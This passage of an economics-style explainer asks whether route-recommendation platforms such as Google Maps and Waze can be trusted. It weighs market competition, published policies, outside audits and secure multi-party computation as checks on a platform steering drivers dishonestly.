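Competition may not be enough to make a platform trustworthy, for two reasons. First, the theorem assumes that rivals have equally good data, but the largest app receives speeds from the most phones. Second, the market may be less competitive than it looks. In a 2018 survey cited by Tavafoghi and colleagues, Google Maps had 67% of users, Waze (which Google also owns) had 12%, and Apple Maps had 11%. They respond that even a dominant platform would disclose everything for free to discourage newcomers, if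 entering the market is cheap.

None of these models covers a company that runs both a navigation service and a fleet of vehicles. Such a company would have the same motive as the scout to send everyone else to B on a clear day, and it would have far more influence.

### What agents could check

A driver with a private recommendation sees one message a day and cannot tell a fair lottery from a rigged one. The simplest remedy is for the platform to publish its policy. In theory it loses nothing by doing so, because drivers in these models already know the policy. To show that it follows the policy, the platform could publish the state of A each evening, with the number of drivers it sent each way. Yesterday's figures reveal nothing about today if accidents on different days are unrelated. But if roadworks block A for a week, drivers can infer from the figures that A is still blocked, which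 the platform needs to hide. It then has to choose between publishing the figures and keeping trips shorter.

Waze publishes some of its rules for reports, but researchers had to use simulated cars to infer how it weighed speeds.

Those experiments were a kind of outside audit, though the company had not invited them. An auditor with access to the platform's records could do much more. If the platform secretly sent all 40 of its own vans down A on a clear day, the auditor could detect it from that morning's records alone, since a fair lottery would send them all that way less than once in a hundred million times. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires Google Maps to undergo an independent audit every year, but the auditor checks whether the service meets its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks it creates, and does not test whether drivers receive honest advice about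 routes.

Agents could also pool their reports without relying on one operator. In secure multi-party computation, several organizations jointly calculate a result from private inputs that none of them can read. Danish farmers used it in 2008 to trade sugar-beet contracts, with three servers run by separate parties calculating the price. A similar arrangement could collect drivers' reports and draw the lottery for A without giving any one company control of the outcome. It would be harder to run for a whole city because traffic changes by the minute, and neither Waze nor Google Maps works this way.

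Agents already use a cruder version, the public ledger. Anyone can recompute the scores in the ERC-8004 registries, so no operator can falsify the arithmetic, but the ratings behind those scores may come from Sybils. Shared computation guarantees only that the platform applies its rule correctly to the reports it receives. If the scout's false "accident" were the only report from road A, even an incorruptible platform would send every driver to B.
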